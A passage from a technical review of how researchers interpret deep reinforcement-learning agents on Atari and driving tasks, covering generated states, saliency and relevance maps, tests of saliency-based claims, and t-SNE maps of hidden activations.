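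The perfect result in Pong could mean that the reconstructions show an ordinary ball, or that the ball is hard to see and the agent is responding to a faint pattern that a person wouldn't notice. Both are possible because L_a rewards any change to the pixels that restores the right Q-values. Testing the reconstructions on a second agent, trained separately and not used to train the generator, would help to tell the difference. If that agent also scored well, the reconstructions would probably contain an ordinary ball.

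The test also covers only reconstructions of frames from normal play. A search for extreme Q-values can lead to codes unlike those of any real frame, and these may not decode into valid states even if the reconstructions score well.

### The oxygen meter and the pedestrians

In Seaquest, many of the states that maximized a Q-value showed a low or nearly empty oxygen meter. Surfacing is the only sensible move then, but the low meter appeared for every action, not just for "up". Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. When they watched it play, it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

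The recorded games confirm the flaw, but the pictures alone are weaker evidence. All the Q-values include the value of the state, so maximizing any one of them should give similar pictures, even for a good agent. The low oxygen meter is also suspicious, because the agent gave high values to states in which it was about to die. But an agent that seldom surfaces produces many training frames with low oxygen, so the generator may produce a low meter most of the time regardless of the target. Counting low meters in random samples from the generator, with no target, would show how much the search added.

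The researchers admit that they could have found the flaw by looking through the 10,000 training frames, but they argue that reviewing a handful of generated states takes much less time.

They also applied T± to a Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, and the generated states again showed low oxygen and nearby enemies. ACKTR belongs to a family of methods that normally output a preference for each action and a single value for the state. A wide spread in these preferences shows that the agent strongly favours one action, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the actions differ greatly in expected reward.

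In the second case, an agent learned to drive a car in a simulator where pedestrians cross carefully, at traffic lights or when no car is coming. The researchers generated states in which the agent predicted a low return and examined 16 of them. The pictures contained other cars, red lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They concluded that the agent didn't recognize the danger to pedestrians. When they tested it in an environment where people cross while looking at their phones, it ran over the pedestrians.

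Again the prediction was correct, but the generator could have produced the same pictures for a careful driver. Its training scenes came from the environment with careful pedestrians, who rarely step in front of a moving car, so few or none showed a near-collision. A better test would train the generator on scenes with distracted pedestrians and repeat the search with the same agent. If the low-return states still didn't include people in the road, the omission would come from the agent. A simpler test would place a pedestrian in front of the car and check whether the agent's predicted return falls.

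In an earlier experiment, some of the states that the same approach generated for braking showed an empty road. These scenes were ordinary and the agent's response to them was wrong, so missing training data doesn't explain the fault.

### Telling the agent's contribution from the generator's

A realistic generated image is not evidence that the agent has learned anything. Rupprecht and colleagues obtained reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, a game where their DQN had failed to learn a meaningful policy. The generator had learned to draw the rooms and figures from its training frames, so it could produce them regardless of the agent's Q-values.

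The simplest control is to keep the generator and replace the agent with an untrained one. Features that appear for both agents probably come from the generator, while features that appear only for the trained agent are more likely to reflect something it has learned. The experimenter can then add these features to real frames, or remove them, and see whether the Q-values change.

The generator's loss depends on the agent, however, so the states it generates are biased by what the agent responds to. If the agent's output hardly changes when a pedestrian appears, the pedestrian's pixels get almost no weight in L_p, and training does little to make the generator draw them well. An object can therefore be missing from a generated state because the training frames didn't include it, because the agent's weak response to it kept the generator from learning it, or because it didn't improve the search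 objective. Training a second generator with equal weights on all pixels would help with large objects, but it would lose the small ones that the weights were meant to preserve.

Rupprecht and colleagues also checked whether the generator copies its training data. They compared generated states with the closest training frame and counted the pixels that differed by at least 25%. In 73% of the samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed by this much. This makes exact copying unlikely, but blur or a small shift of the scenery can change many pixels without creating a new situation. In Seaquest, they looked for the training frame with the most similar target value. That frame showed the submarine in a similar situation with enemies in different places, which is better evidence that the generator can recombine parts of its training frames.

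### Whether the frames form a possible motion

A DQN's input is a stack of four frames, so one convincing frame is not enough. If the ball in Pong moves right at a steady speed, it might be at columns 40, 43, 46 and 49 in the four frames. A generated stack might put it at 40, 43, 43 and 49, or leave it out of one frame. The game would never produce either stack, but the network can still give it a high Q-value. An autoencoder trained on whole stacks will learn that objects usually move smoothly, but none of the three parts of the loss measures motion separately.

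The preprint shows one picture for each Atari state and doesn't explain how the generator handled the other frames in the stack. Each state generated for the driving simulator has eight frames, but the figure shows only the first. Readers can't tell from these pictures whether the motion is possible.

An experimenter could locate each object in all the generated frames and compare its speed with speeds in real play. Such and colleagues note that the Atari console's memory has only 1,024 bits, which contain the full state of the game. A stricter check would be to look for memory contents that reproduce the generated situation, run the game for a few frames and feed the resulting stack to the agent. If the Q-value dropped sharply, the agent had been responding to something that the game doesn't produce.

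Another solution is to generate the sequence with a network that has learned how the game works. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues trained a simulator of the game CoinRun and ran a fixed agent inside it (*Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, slides presented by Lee Sharkey). The agent chooses an action, the simulator produces the next frame, and the gradient can flow back through both, so the search can change the code from which the sequence starts. The search can target a property of the whole sequence, such as a particular series of actions, or a value that is higher in the second half than in the first.

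The researchers also argue for a simulator because an agent may use its surroundings as a memory, and gradients can't pass through an ordinary game. This matters for behaviour that takes many steps, but it doesn't explain why direct synthesis fails for a single Q-value of a standard DQN, since that value depends only on the four stacked frames.

A related article, *Saliency as causality*, exists only as an unfinished draft, with placeholders for most figures and statistics. According to the draft, most single units in the agent's hidden state were hard to interpret with the simulator, but certain directions gave more meaningful sequences. The draft leaves blank what those directions represented. The simulator also had visible faults. It worked with black backgrounds, and the game sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin, which ends a real level.

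### World models and diffusion models as generators

Much of the later work on generated states starts with a real state and looks for a similar one in which the agent would act differently. Such counterfactual explanations, already used for video classifiers, suit Q-networks because the two states share most of their value, so the changes between them should relate to the choice of action. Olson and colleagues investigated such changes for Atari agents in 2021, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

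*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found that only five of 54 works that explain single actions generate counterfactual states. It compares two such states for Ms. Pac-Man, both meant to show when the agent would move left instead of right. In one, Ms. Pac-Man has disappeared from the screen. The agent may well choose "left" on that input, but the image doesn't give the viewer a useful explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods to agents only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

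Newer generators can replace the autoencoder. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after each action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse world model, which predicts what the state would have had to be for the agent to prefer another action. In a user study, people who saw these states understood the agent's policy significantly better. An explanation can help people and still be wrong about the network, so researchers should also run the predicted state through the agent to check that it chooses the other action.

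Diffusion models could also help with the motion in a stack, because they can be conditioned on the preceding frames. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined such a model with guidance from an agent's Q-values. The states were generated to attack the agent by misleading it, not to explain it, but the work suggests that Q-values can steer a modern generator.

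*Look Back* (2026) adapted a diffusion world model to generate what would have happened in Chrome Dino if the player had acted differently. In this game, a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random, whatever the player does. Simply generating a second future with a different action might also change the obstacles, so a viewer couldn't tell which differences the action had caused. The method instead infers the randomness behind what really happened and reuses it with the new action. It was designed to train better agents, but it could also show the futures that follow two actions with different Q-values, with everything else held constant.

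Researchers have also looked for weaknesses by generating environments in which the agent can act, instead of single screens. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) did this for agents that navigate buildings. One policy's success rate differed by 28.5 percentage points depending on how visible the target was. Further training on environments built around that weakness raised the policy's success rate from 82.1% to 85.6%, while random or merely difficult environments brought little improvement. Because the agent acts in these environments, researchers can measure its failures instead of inferring a weakness from what 16 generated pictures leave out.

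## Finding what an agent's values and choices depend on

Generated states show what an agent responds to in general, but not why it moved left at one moment of a recorded game. To explain a particular moment, researchers use attribution, as they do for video clips. For an agent, they need to explain both how much reward it predicts and which action it takes. A part of the screen can matter a great deal for one and not at all for the other.

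### Gradients of values and advantages

The quickest saliency map to compute for a DQN is the gradient of a Q-value, |∂Q(s, a)/∂s|, which has one number for every pixel in each of the four stacked frames. But a Q-value depends mostly on the state and only slightly on the action. Wang and colleagues, who designed the dueling network, report that in Seaquest the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best's by only about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. The maps for two actions, such as "left" and "right", will therefore probably look similar.

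The dueling network computes the state value V and the advantage A in separate branches, so Wang and colleagues could draw a map for each. They used |∂V(s)/∂s| and |∂A(s, a*)/∂s|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage. In Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was almost empty when the road ahead was clear, and it highlighted a car when one was directly in front of the player. Both maps show what one would hope to see, but the paper includes only two moments of play.

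The two branches also don't separate value from choice perfectly. Adding 5 to V and subtracting 5 from every advantage leaves the Q-values unchanged, so training alone doesn't settle how to divide them. The network therefore subtracts the average advantage:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean A(s, a′)

If part of the screen raises every output of the advantage branch equally, subtracting the average output cancels the effect. A gradient map of A(s, a*) alone would still highlight that part of the screen, but a gradient map of A(s, a*) minus the average would not. A standard DQN has no branches, so an experimenter can instead map the highest Q-value to see what the state's value depends on, and the gap between the two highest Q-values to see what the choice of action depends on.

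### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read. They suggest that this is because a gradient describes tiny changes to pixels, and the changes that affect the output most may look like nothing that happens in the game. They blurred one small spot at a time instead, with the blur fading over a distance of about five pixels. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, leaves the agent less certain where the ball is. The program runs the agent on the original frame I and the blurred frame I′ and computes two scores:

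S_π = ½ ‖ π(I) − π(I′) ‖²

S_V = ½ ( V(I) − V(I′) )²

π stands for the logits of the actions and V for the estimated value. The program centres the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80 × 80 frame, and draws the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red.

Greydanus and colleagues trained these agents with A3C rather than deep Q-learning. In A3C, one network outputs both a policy and a value. The agents see one frame at a time and have a recurrent memory of earlier ones, whereas a DQN receives four frames at once, with the same ball in each. Blurring the ball in only the newest frame may look like a change in its motion, while blurring the same spot in all four may miss a fast ball in some of them. Anyone who publishes such a map for a DQN should say which frames they blurred.

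Blurring also does not change an area of uniform colour, so if an agent moves into a gap because the gap is empty, the gap will stay dark on the map.

### Passing the output back in shares

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of the layer before it, then divides each neuron's amount among the neurons of the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it on several kinds of agent, including DQNs, and give the general rule:

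Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the later layer, and qᵢⱼ measures how much neuron i contributes to neuron j. The shares for each neuron j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

For Atari agents, Beylier and colleagues counted only positive contributions. Suppose three neurons contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a neuron whose output is 3. The rule assigns them relevances of 2.25, 0.75 and 0, which again add up to 3. The third neuron gets no relevance, even though silencing it would raise the output to 4. In the first layer, the shares depend on the squared weights, not on the pixel values, so even a black pixel, which has a value of zero, can receive relevance.

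This takes far fewer runs of the network than blurring. To explain a choice, the experimenter should start from the gap between two Q-values, because relevance computed from one Q-value mostly shows what the state's value depends on. The process can also stop at a hidden layer. The CoinRun study used another method, integrated gradients, to divide the output among hidden activations.

### Separating value from choice

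Which part of the screen appears to matter most can depend on the quantity being measured. Suppose an agent's Q-values for left, right and stay are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, so it moves right. The screen shows a timer that has nearly run out and an enemy on the left. Blurring the timer changes the Q-values to 2.0, 2.2 and 1.9. Each rises by 1.0, and the agent still moves right. Blurring the enemy changes them to 1.3, 1.2 and 0.9. Only the value for left rises, by 0.3, but the agent now moves left.

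| | Timer blurred | Enemy blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | right | left |
| Change in the highest Q-value | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Change in Q(right) | +1.0 | 0 |
| ½ ‖ΔQ‖², all three Q-values | 1.5 | 0.045 |
| Change in Q(right) minus the best alternative | 0 | −0.3 |

The timer has a large effect on the reward the agent expects but doesn't affect its action. The enemy changes the action but has only a small effect on the expected reward, so a map of ½ ‖ΔQ‖² would show the timer 33 times as bright as the enemy.

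The reason becomes clear when the squared change is split in two. If m is the average change over the n actions,

Σ ( ΔQₐ )² = n m² + Σ ( ΔQₐ − m )²

For the timer this is 3 = 3 + 0, and for the enemy 0.09 = 0.03 + 0.06. The term n m² comes from a shift that all actions share, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest value. The agent changes its action when another action's value rises relative to the chosen action's by more than the margin between them, which was 0.2 here.

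The quantity to plot depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The change in the highest Q-value shows what the expected reward depends on. The change in its margin over the best alternative shows what the choice depends on. This change should keep its sign, because a blur can also make the agent favour its action more strongly. The change in Q(right) − Q(left) shows why the agent moved right instead of left.

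Saliency maps for agents that output a policy need similar care. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but S_π still counts it as a change. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities, but those maps may highlight some things that have no effect on the agent's behaviour.

### Specific and relevant attribution

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in chess. In one position, the engine Stockfish moved a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen played no part in the trap, but removing it changed the value of every move, so measures based on total change marked it as important.

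Their method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how far the share of the chosen action falls when a feature disappears. This drop, Δp, makes the result specific to the action. The method then leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the others before and after, and measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between them. A large D lowers the relevance K:

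K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 K Δp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. In the example above, blurring the timer doesn't change any of the shares, so Δp and S are zero. Blurring the enemy lowers the share of "right" from 0.391 to 0.351, and K is 0.99, so S is 0.076. SARFA therefore ranks the enemy above the timer, as a map of the choice should.

However, S depends on the units of reward. If the game awarded ten times as many points and every Q-value were ten times as large, the agent would make the same choices, but S for the enemy would rise from 0.076 to 0.67. Values of S from games with different rewards are therefore hard to compare.

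The relevance term also rests on a debatable idea of what explains a move. In the chess position, removing a black pawn made another bishop move better. Puri and colleagues treat the pawn as irrelevant because it did not affect the move that Stockfish played. But someone who wants to know why Stockfish rejected the other move would want to see the pawn highlighted, because it helped make that move worse. The same objection applies to the enemy in the example, since blurring it changes only the value of moving left.

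To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings from 1600 to 2000:

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Change in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The text describes the last kind of map as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures, so the results for the two older methods are uncertain. The study also measures how well the map works as a hint. Stockfish had already found the right move, and a map of the pieces involved helps a player find it too. This is useful but indirect evidence about what the program's decision depended on.

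In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched the majority's choices better than the older methods did. Chess suits the method because removing a piece usually leaves a legal position. Puri and colleagues point out that changing other inputs can create impossible states, such as Pong without a paddle. They also note that SARFA tests one feature at a time and, like blurring, can't show that an empty square mattered.

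### What the maps suggested about Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to study agents that played better than people at Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But according to the maps, as the ball approached, the agent's policy depended on little except its own paddle, and not even on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the ball and this opponent are predictable.

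The agent's memory could also explain the map. The method blurs the ball only in the current frame, so an agent that remembers the ball's position and speed loses little information. An agent that follows the ball closely could therefore produce the same map. Changing the ball's course mid-flight would show which explanation is right, because an agent that plays a fixed series of moves would miss.

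In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, which suggests that the agent aims instead of firing at random. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The value map highlighted the tunnel's location within 20 frames and continued to do so for the next 70.

The maps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents depended on the corridors, not the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. An Enduro agent depended on the distant mountains instead of a nearby car.

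### Agents trained to rely on hints

Nobody knew the real strategies of the agents interpreted in these ways. To create a case where the strategy was known, Greydanus and colleagues added to the top of each frame a row of pixels that encoded an expert agent's move. They trained new agents to copy the expert, which these agents could do by reading the hint pixels. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels and had to use the rest of the screen. After three million frames, both kinds scored at or above the human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with high saliency on the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them.

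They then showed videos of the two Breakout agents to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Can't tell | Agent with hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, though eight still chose the wrong agent. With the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the main information the other agent used. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look at the same agents may explain part of the improvement.

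The planted hints are good evidence that blurring can find a part of the screen that a policy depends on. But they are an easy case, because the hint is separate from the game and has only one possible use. A tunnel in Breakout could matter to an agent for many reasons, and a map shows where the tunnel is but not why it matters.

### Claims that nobody tested

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of behaviour, and only three were tested with an experiment. Eight of the 46 came from Greydanus and colleagues' case studies, including the ones about Pong, aiming and tunnels, and none of those eight was tested. One of the three tested claims was Rupprecht and colleagues' finding about oxygen in Seaquest, which came from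 generated states, so only two of the tested claims were based on saliency maps.

Atrey and colleagues mainly object that many of the claims are unfalsifiable. One paper explained that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. They ask what experiment could show that the agent had not made this mistake. One could make the claim testable by replacing the diver with an enemy and checking whether the Q-values stay the same, but the paper did not propose this test. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

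They then tested three claims of this form on agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. They ran the games in ToyBox, a version of Atari that lets experimenters change the game's state directly. Moving an object in ToyBox produces a normal screen, whereas blurring produces one the game would never show. For each claim they drew gradient maps, blur maps and object maps, which are made by masking one object at a time.

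The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers reasoned that, if so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. They moved the bricks sideways, and the tunnel's saliency fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not restore the original pattern. This refutes the claim that the agent represents tunnels in general. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in the place where it usually digs one, and the comparison of saliency maps does not show where it sent the ball afterwards.

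The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, used the displayed score as a guide to its position in a memorized route. The score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested this explanation. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent collected less reward, to a degree that varied with the change, and often died early, but the saliency of the score hardly differed from that in the normal game. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

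Changing the score affected how the agent played, so the maps had correctly identified something that its policy depended on. But they looked the same whether the altered score hurt the agent's play a little or a lot, and they didn't show how the agent used the score.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers had formed this impression by watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies by hand, the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04. In the blur maps, nearer enemies were slightly more salient during recorded play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. This correlation nearly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that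 something other than distance had caused it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but poor for explaining. They tested only a few claims on two games and call their choice of agent arbitrary, so their results don't show how often claims based on saliency maps are false. But three plausible readings of the maps failed or needed qualification when tested.

### Comparing agents with human players

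One reply has been to make the maps more rigorous. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares perturbation methods. This can help an experimenter choose a method, but a better map doesn't make it any safer to infer what the agent has learned from a salient region, which is the step Atrey and colleagues object to.

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the gaze of expert human players as an outside standard. They took eye-tracking data from people who played Atari games almost frame by frame, and trained a network to predict where a person would look on any screen. They then drew blur maps for agents trained on six games with PPO, another method that learns a policy directly.

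The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it. During training it also rose and fell with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. The relation to the score was weaker for maps of moving pixels (0.40) and negative for maps of colour and contrast (−0.26). Across trained agents from other methods, including DQN, those whose maps were closer to human gaze also tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.63 over five games.

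The final similarity of 0.32 is modest, and more than half of it was there before the agents had learned anything, presumably because untrained networks and people both respond to conspicuous objects. The high correlation during training is also less impressive than it looks, since any two quantities that increase steadily will correlate. Gaze is also an incomplete guide to what matters. Guo and colleagues point out that people remember objects without looking at them, which is why the study used a second measure that penalizes an agent only for missing what people look at.

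Their more useful result came from varying the discount factor γ while keeping the rest of the training the same. The maps were most like human gaze at γ = 0.9. A Breakout agent with γ = 0.9 depended mainly on the ball, while one with γ = 0.9999 depended on the display of remaining lives, which affects the score only much later. In Seaquest, agents with γ = 0.9 depended on enemies approaching them and scored 15% higher than the default agents at 0.99, whose maps also highlighted the oxygen meter. A map of what an agent depends on may therefore reflect how much weight it gives to later rewards as much as what it has learned to recognize.

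Guo and colleagues also compared the agent's maps with human gaze in the frames just before it lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps matched gaze less closely than usual, and the researchers concluded that the agent had failed to notice the danger. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps matched gaze more closely than usual, and the researchers took this to mean that the agent saw the ghost and chose badly. But when a ghost is about to catch the player, the two are close together and there is little else for a person or an agent to respond to, which could also explain the closer match. Comparing these frames with equally dangerous ones that the agent survived would be a fairer test.

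### Following saliency through training

Beylier and colleagues, in a study first posted in November 2025, answer Atrey and colleagues more directly because they tie the maps to experiments on behaviour. They label objects such as the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score, and add up the relevance of the pixels in each. They average these sums over 50 fixed screens to get a profile of what they call the agent's attention. Since the screens stay the same, any change in the profile during training must come from changes in the agent's weights. This also helps address the suspicion that saliency maps merely trace edges in the picture, though randomizing the weights can test that more directly.

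They trained ten agents with each of four methods: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. In Breakout, relevance first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle under all four methods, before the agents' results improved much. Later, the bricks came to account for about 60% of the relevance in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO nevertheless reached similar scores of around 400, while DQN levelled off at about 200.

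If the profiles are right, changing the bricks should harm DQN and QR-DQN but not A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the rewards of DQN and QR-DQN fell almost to zero, while those of A2C and PPO barely changed. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. Nearly all the claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey lacked this kind of test.

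The researchers traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which a DQN learns repeatedly. With buffers of 100 or 1,000 steps, the bricks' share in DQN agents was close to that in A2C and PPO, and the agents coped better with recoloured bricks. With buffers of 100,000 or a million steps, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN. These figures are averages over only three agents per setting.

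The profile doesn't separate value from choice, because it starts from the last hidden layer, which feeds all of an agent's outputs. The remaining bricks largely determine how many points are left to win, so they are useful to a DQN for predicting reward even if they rarely affect where the paddle should go. Recolouring them could still ruin its play. When the best action's Q-value is only slightly higher than the others, as in Seaquest, a disturbance in the estimate of future reward can change the order of the actions if it affects them even slightly unequally. Computing one profile for the highest Q-value and another for the gap between the two highest would show whether the bricks matter to the choice of action.

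Beylier and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and blurring, and found the same differences between the four methods. They preferred relevance propagation because it puts most of the relevance on objects, while the other three put more than 60% on the background. That makes the maps easier to read but doesn't show that they are more accurate, since an agent may depend on the background, as the Enduro agent seemed to depend on the mountains.

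They also built their own version of Pong to see how rewards shape the profile. One group of agents played with a second ball that earned nothing. Another group gained a point for each hit of the second ball and lost one for each miss. The second ball became more relevant than the first only for the group it rewarded. In 100 trials where an agent could reach just one ball, each group mostly went for the ball with the higher relevance, and swapping the colours did not change this. But the agents that earned nothing from the second ball still went after it in some trials, and it still had some relevance in their profiles.

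## Following an agent through its states, memory and plans

A saliency map explains one moment of play, so it leaves out how the agent got there and where it is heading. An agent's actions also determine what it sees next. A Seaquest agent that never dives, for example, never sees a screen with its submarine near the seabed, whereas a video network receives the same clip whatever label it gives. For a recurrent agent, the map also leaves out part of what the decision depends on. A standard DQN computes its Q-values only from the current stack of four frames, but a recurrent agent carries hidden activations forward, so it may act differently on two identical screens.

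The simplest way to follow an agent is to plot its Q-values as a curve. The researchers who trained DQNs on 49 Atari games in 2015 did this for Pong and Breakout. In Pong, the values of all the actions were around 0.7 as the ball approached. When the paddle started moving toward the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and that of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing the point. In Breakout, the predicted value rose from about 17 to 21 when the ball was about to break through the wall, and to more than 23 once it was through. These curves show when the agent's estimate changes, but not how the network distinguishes one situation from another.

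### Drawing a map of hidden activations

To follow an agent through its states, researchers record the hidden activations at every step of play and map them, usually with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places similar items close together. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded 120,000 game states for each map, along with the 512 activations of the DQN's last hidden layer in each state. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then ran t-SNE.

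t-SNE turns distances into similarities. If hᵢ is the list of activations for state i, the similarity of state j to state i is

p(j|i) = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ² ) / Σₖ exp( −‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ² )

where the sum covers all states except i. The program chooses σᵢ separately for each state so that every state has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all pairs, which gives pᵢⱼ. For the points yᵢ on the map it uses a different formula, which falls off more slowly with distance:

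qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the points to minimize Σ pᵢⱼ log( pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ ).

In Zahavy and colleagues' tool, each point on the map is one game state, and clicking on it displays the screen and a gradient saliency map. Buttons step forward and backward through the game. The experimenter can colour the points by Q-value, time of visit, action taken, or something extracted from the screen, such as the oxygen level in Seaquest. A second, three-dimensional version of the map has arrows that show the agent's moves from state to state.

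### What distances and clusters mean

Close neighbours on the map are usually close in the network too, because the formula heavily penalizes separating them. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001 adds 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, to the total. A pair with p = 0.000001 and a q 100 times smaller than that adds less than 0.00001. Errors in large distances therefore change the total very little, so a pair of clusters twice as far apart as another pair need not be twice as different.

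The size of a cluster is also misleading. Because σᵢ adapts to the density around each state, t-SNE spreads out tight groups and draws loose ones together. A large cluster often means that the agent spent a long time in similar states, not that those states are varied. The axes have no meaning, and a new random start can put the clusters in different places or break one into several. A cluster is more trustworthy if it appears across several random starts and perplexity settings.

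Colouring by value needs particular care. Since a standard DQN's Q-values are weighted sums of the mapped activations, two states can differ in value by at most

| Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) | ≤ ‖wₐ‖ · ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖

where wₐ is the list of weights for action a. States with nearly equal activations must have nearly equal Q-values, even in an untrained network. Smooth regions of colour therefore don't show that the agent has learned to group states by value. Colouring by time has a similar problem. Successive frames look almost the same, so they form threads on a map of almost any network. Drawing the same map from the raw pixels, or from an untrained network, would show how much of the structure comes from the game.

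The team that published the Pong curves also drew a t-SNE map of Space Invaders. It combined states from 30 minutes of human play and two hours of play by the DQN, and the two sets formed overlapping clusters. The researchers concluded that the network's representation carries over to states reached by another player, and that the agent passes through sequences of states similar to a person's. The first conclusion is reasonable, although some of the overlap must come from the game itself, because the enemy ships advance in much the same way whoever is playing. The overlapping points aren't enough to establish the second, because they don't show the order in which the states occurred.

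### Clusters as skills and movements as strategy

Zahavy and colleagues added temporal order by studying how the agent moved between clusters. They were looking for skills, which reinforcement-learning researchers also call options. A skill consists of a set of states where it can begin, a rule for acting while it lasts, and a condition for stopping. To find skills on the map, they looked for groups of clusters that the agent entered and left at well-defined places.

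In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. They differed in the position and direction of the ball. Once the agent entered this group of clusters, it stayed there until it finished the tunnel. It then moved through a single point on the map to a second group, in which the ball bounced above and below the bricks. The researchers interpreted this as a two-part strategy of digging first and then keeping the ball above the wall.

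The one-way movement is weaker evidence than it seems, because destroyed bricks don't come back. Any player who makes a tunnel moves from states without one to states with one and cannot return. The choice of the left side is more informative, since the rules don't require it. An experimenter could find out which transitions are typical of this agent by feeding another player's game into the same network and comparing the arrows.

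The map also showed two faults. States with only a few bricks left kept recurring because the ball was bouncing in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them. The first states of each game formed separate clusters with wrong value estimates. The stack has no earlier frames at that point, so the program fills the gaps with zeros. Zahavy and colleagues suggest repeating the first frame instead.

In Seaquest, the clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver. If it had, the agent usually kept shooting until the oxygen ran low and then rose to refill it, a route the researchers identified as a refuelling skill. The network distinguished states with a diver from others but did not give them higher values, and the agent never collected more than two divers, although the game gives its large bonus for six. Atrey and colleagues criticized the claim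 that the agent mistook a diver for an enemy. That claim comes from this study's saliency maps, and the clusters do not confirm it.

The Pac-Man agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order, one corner at a time. It also gave lower values to states where a 100-point box was visible. Training had capped every reward at 1, so the box counted no more than an ordinary brick.

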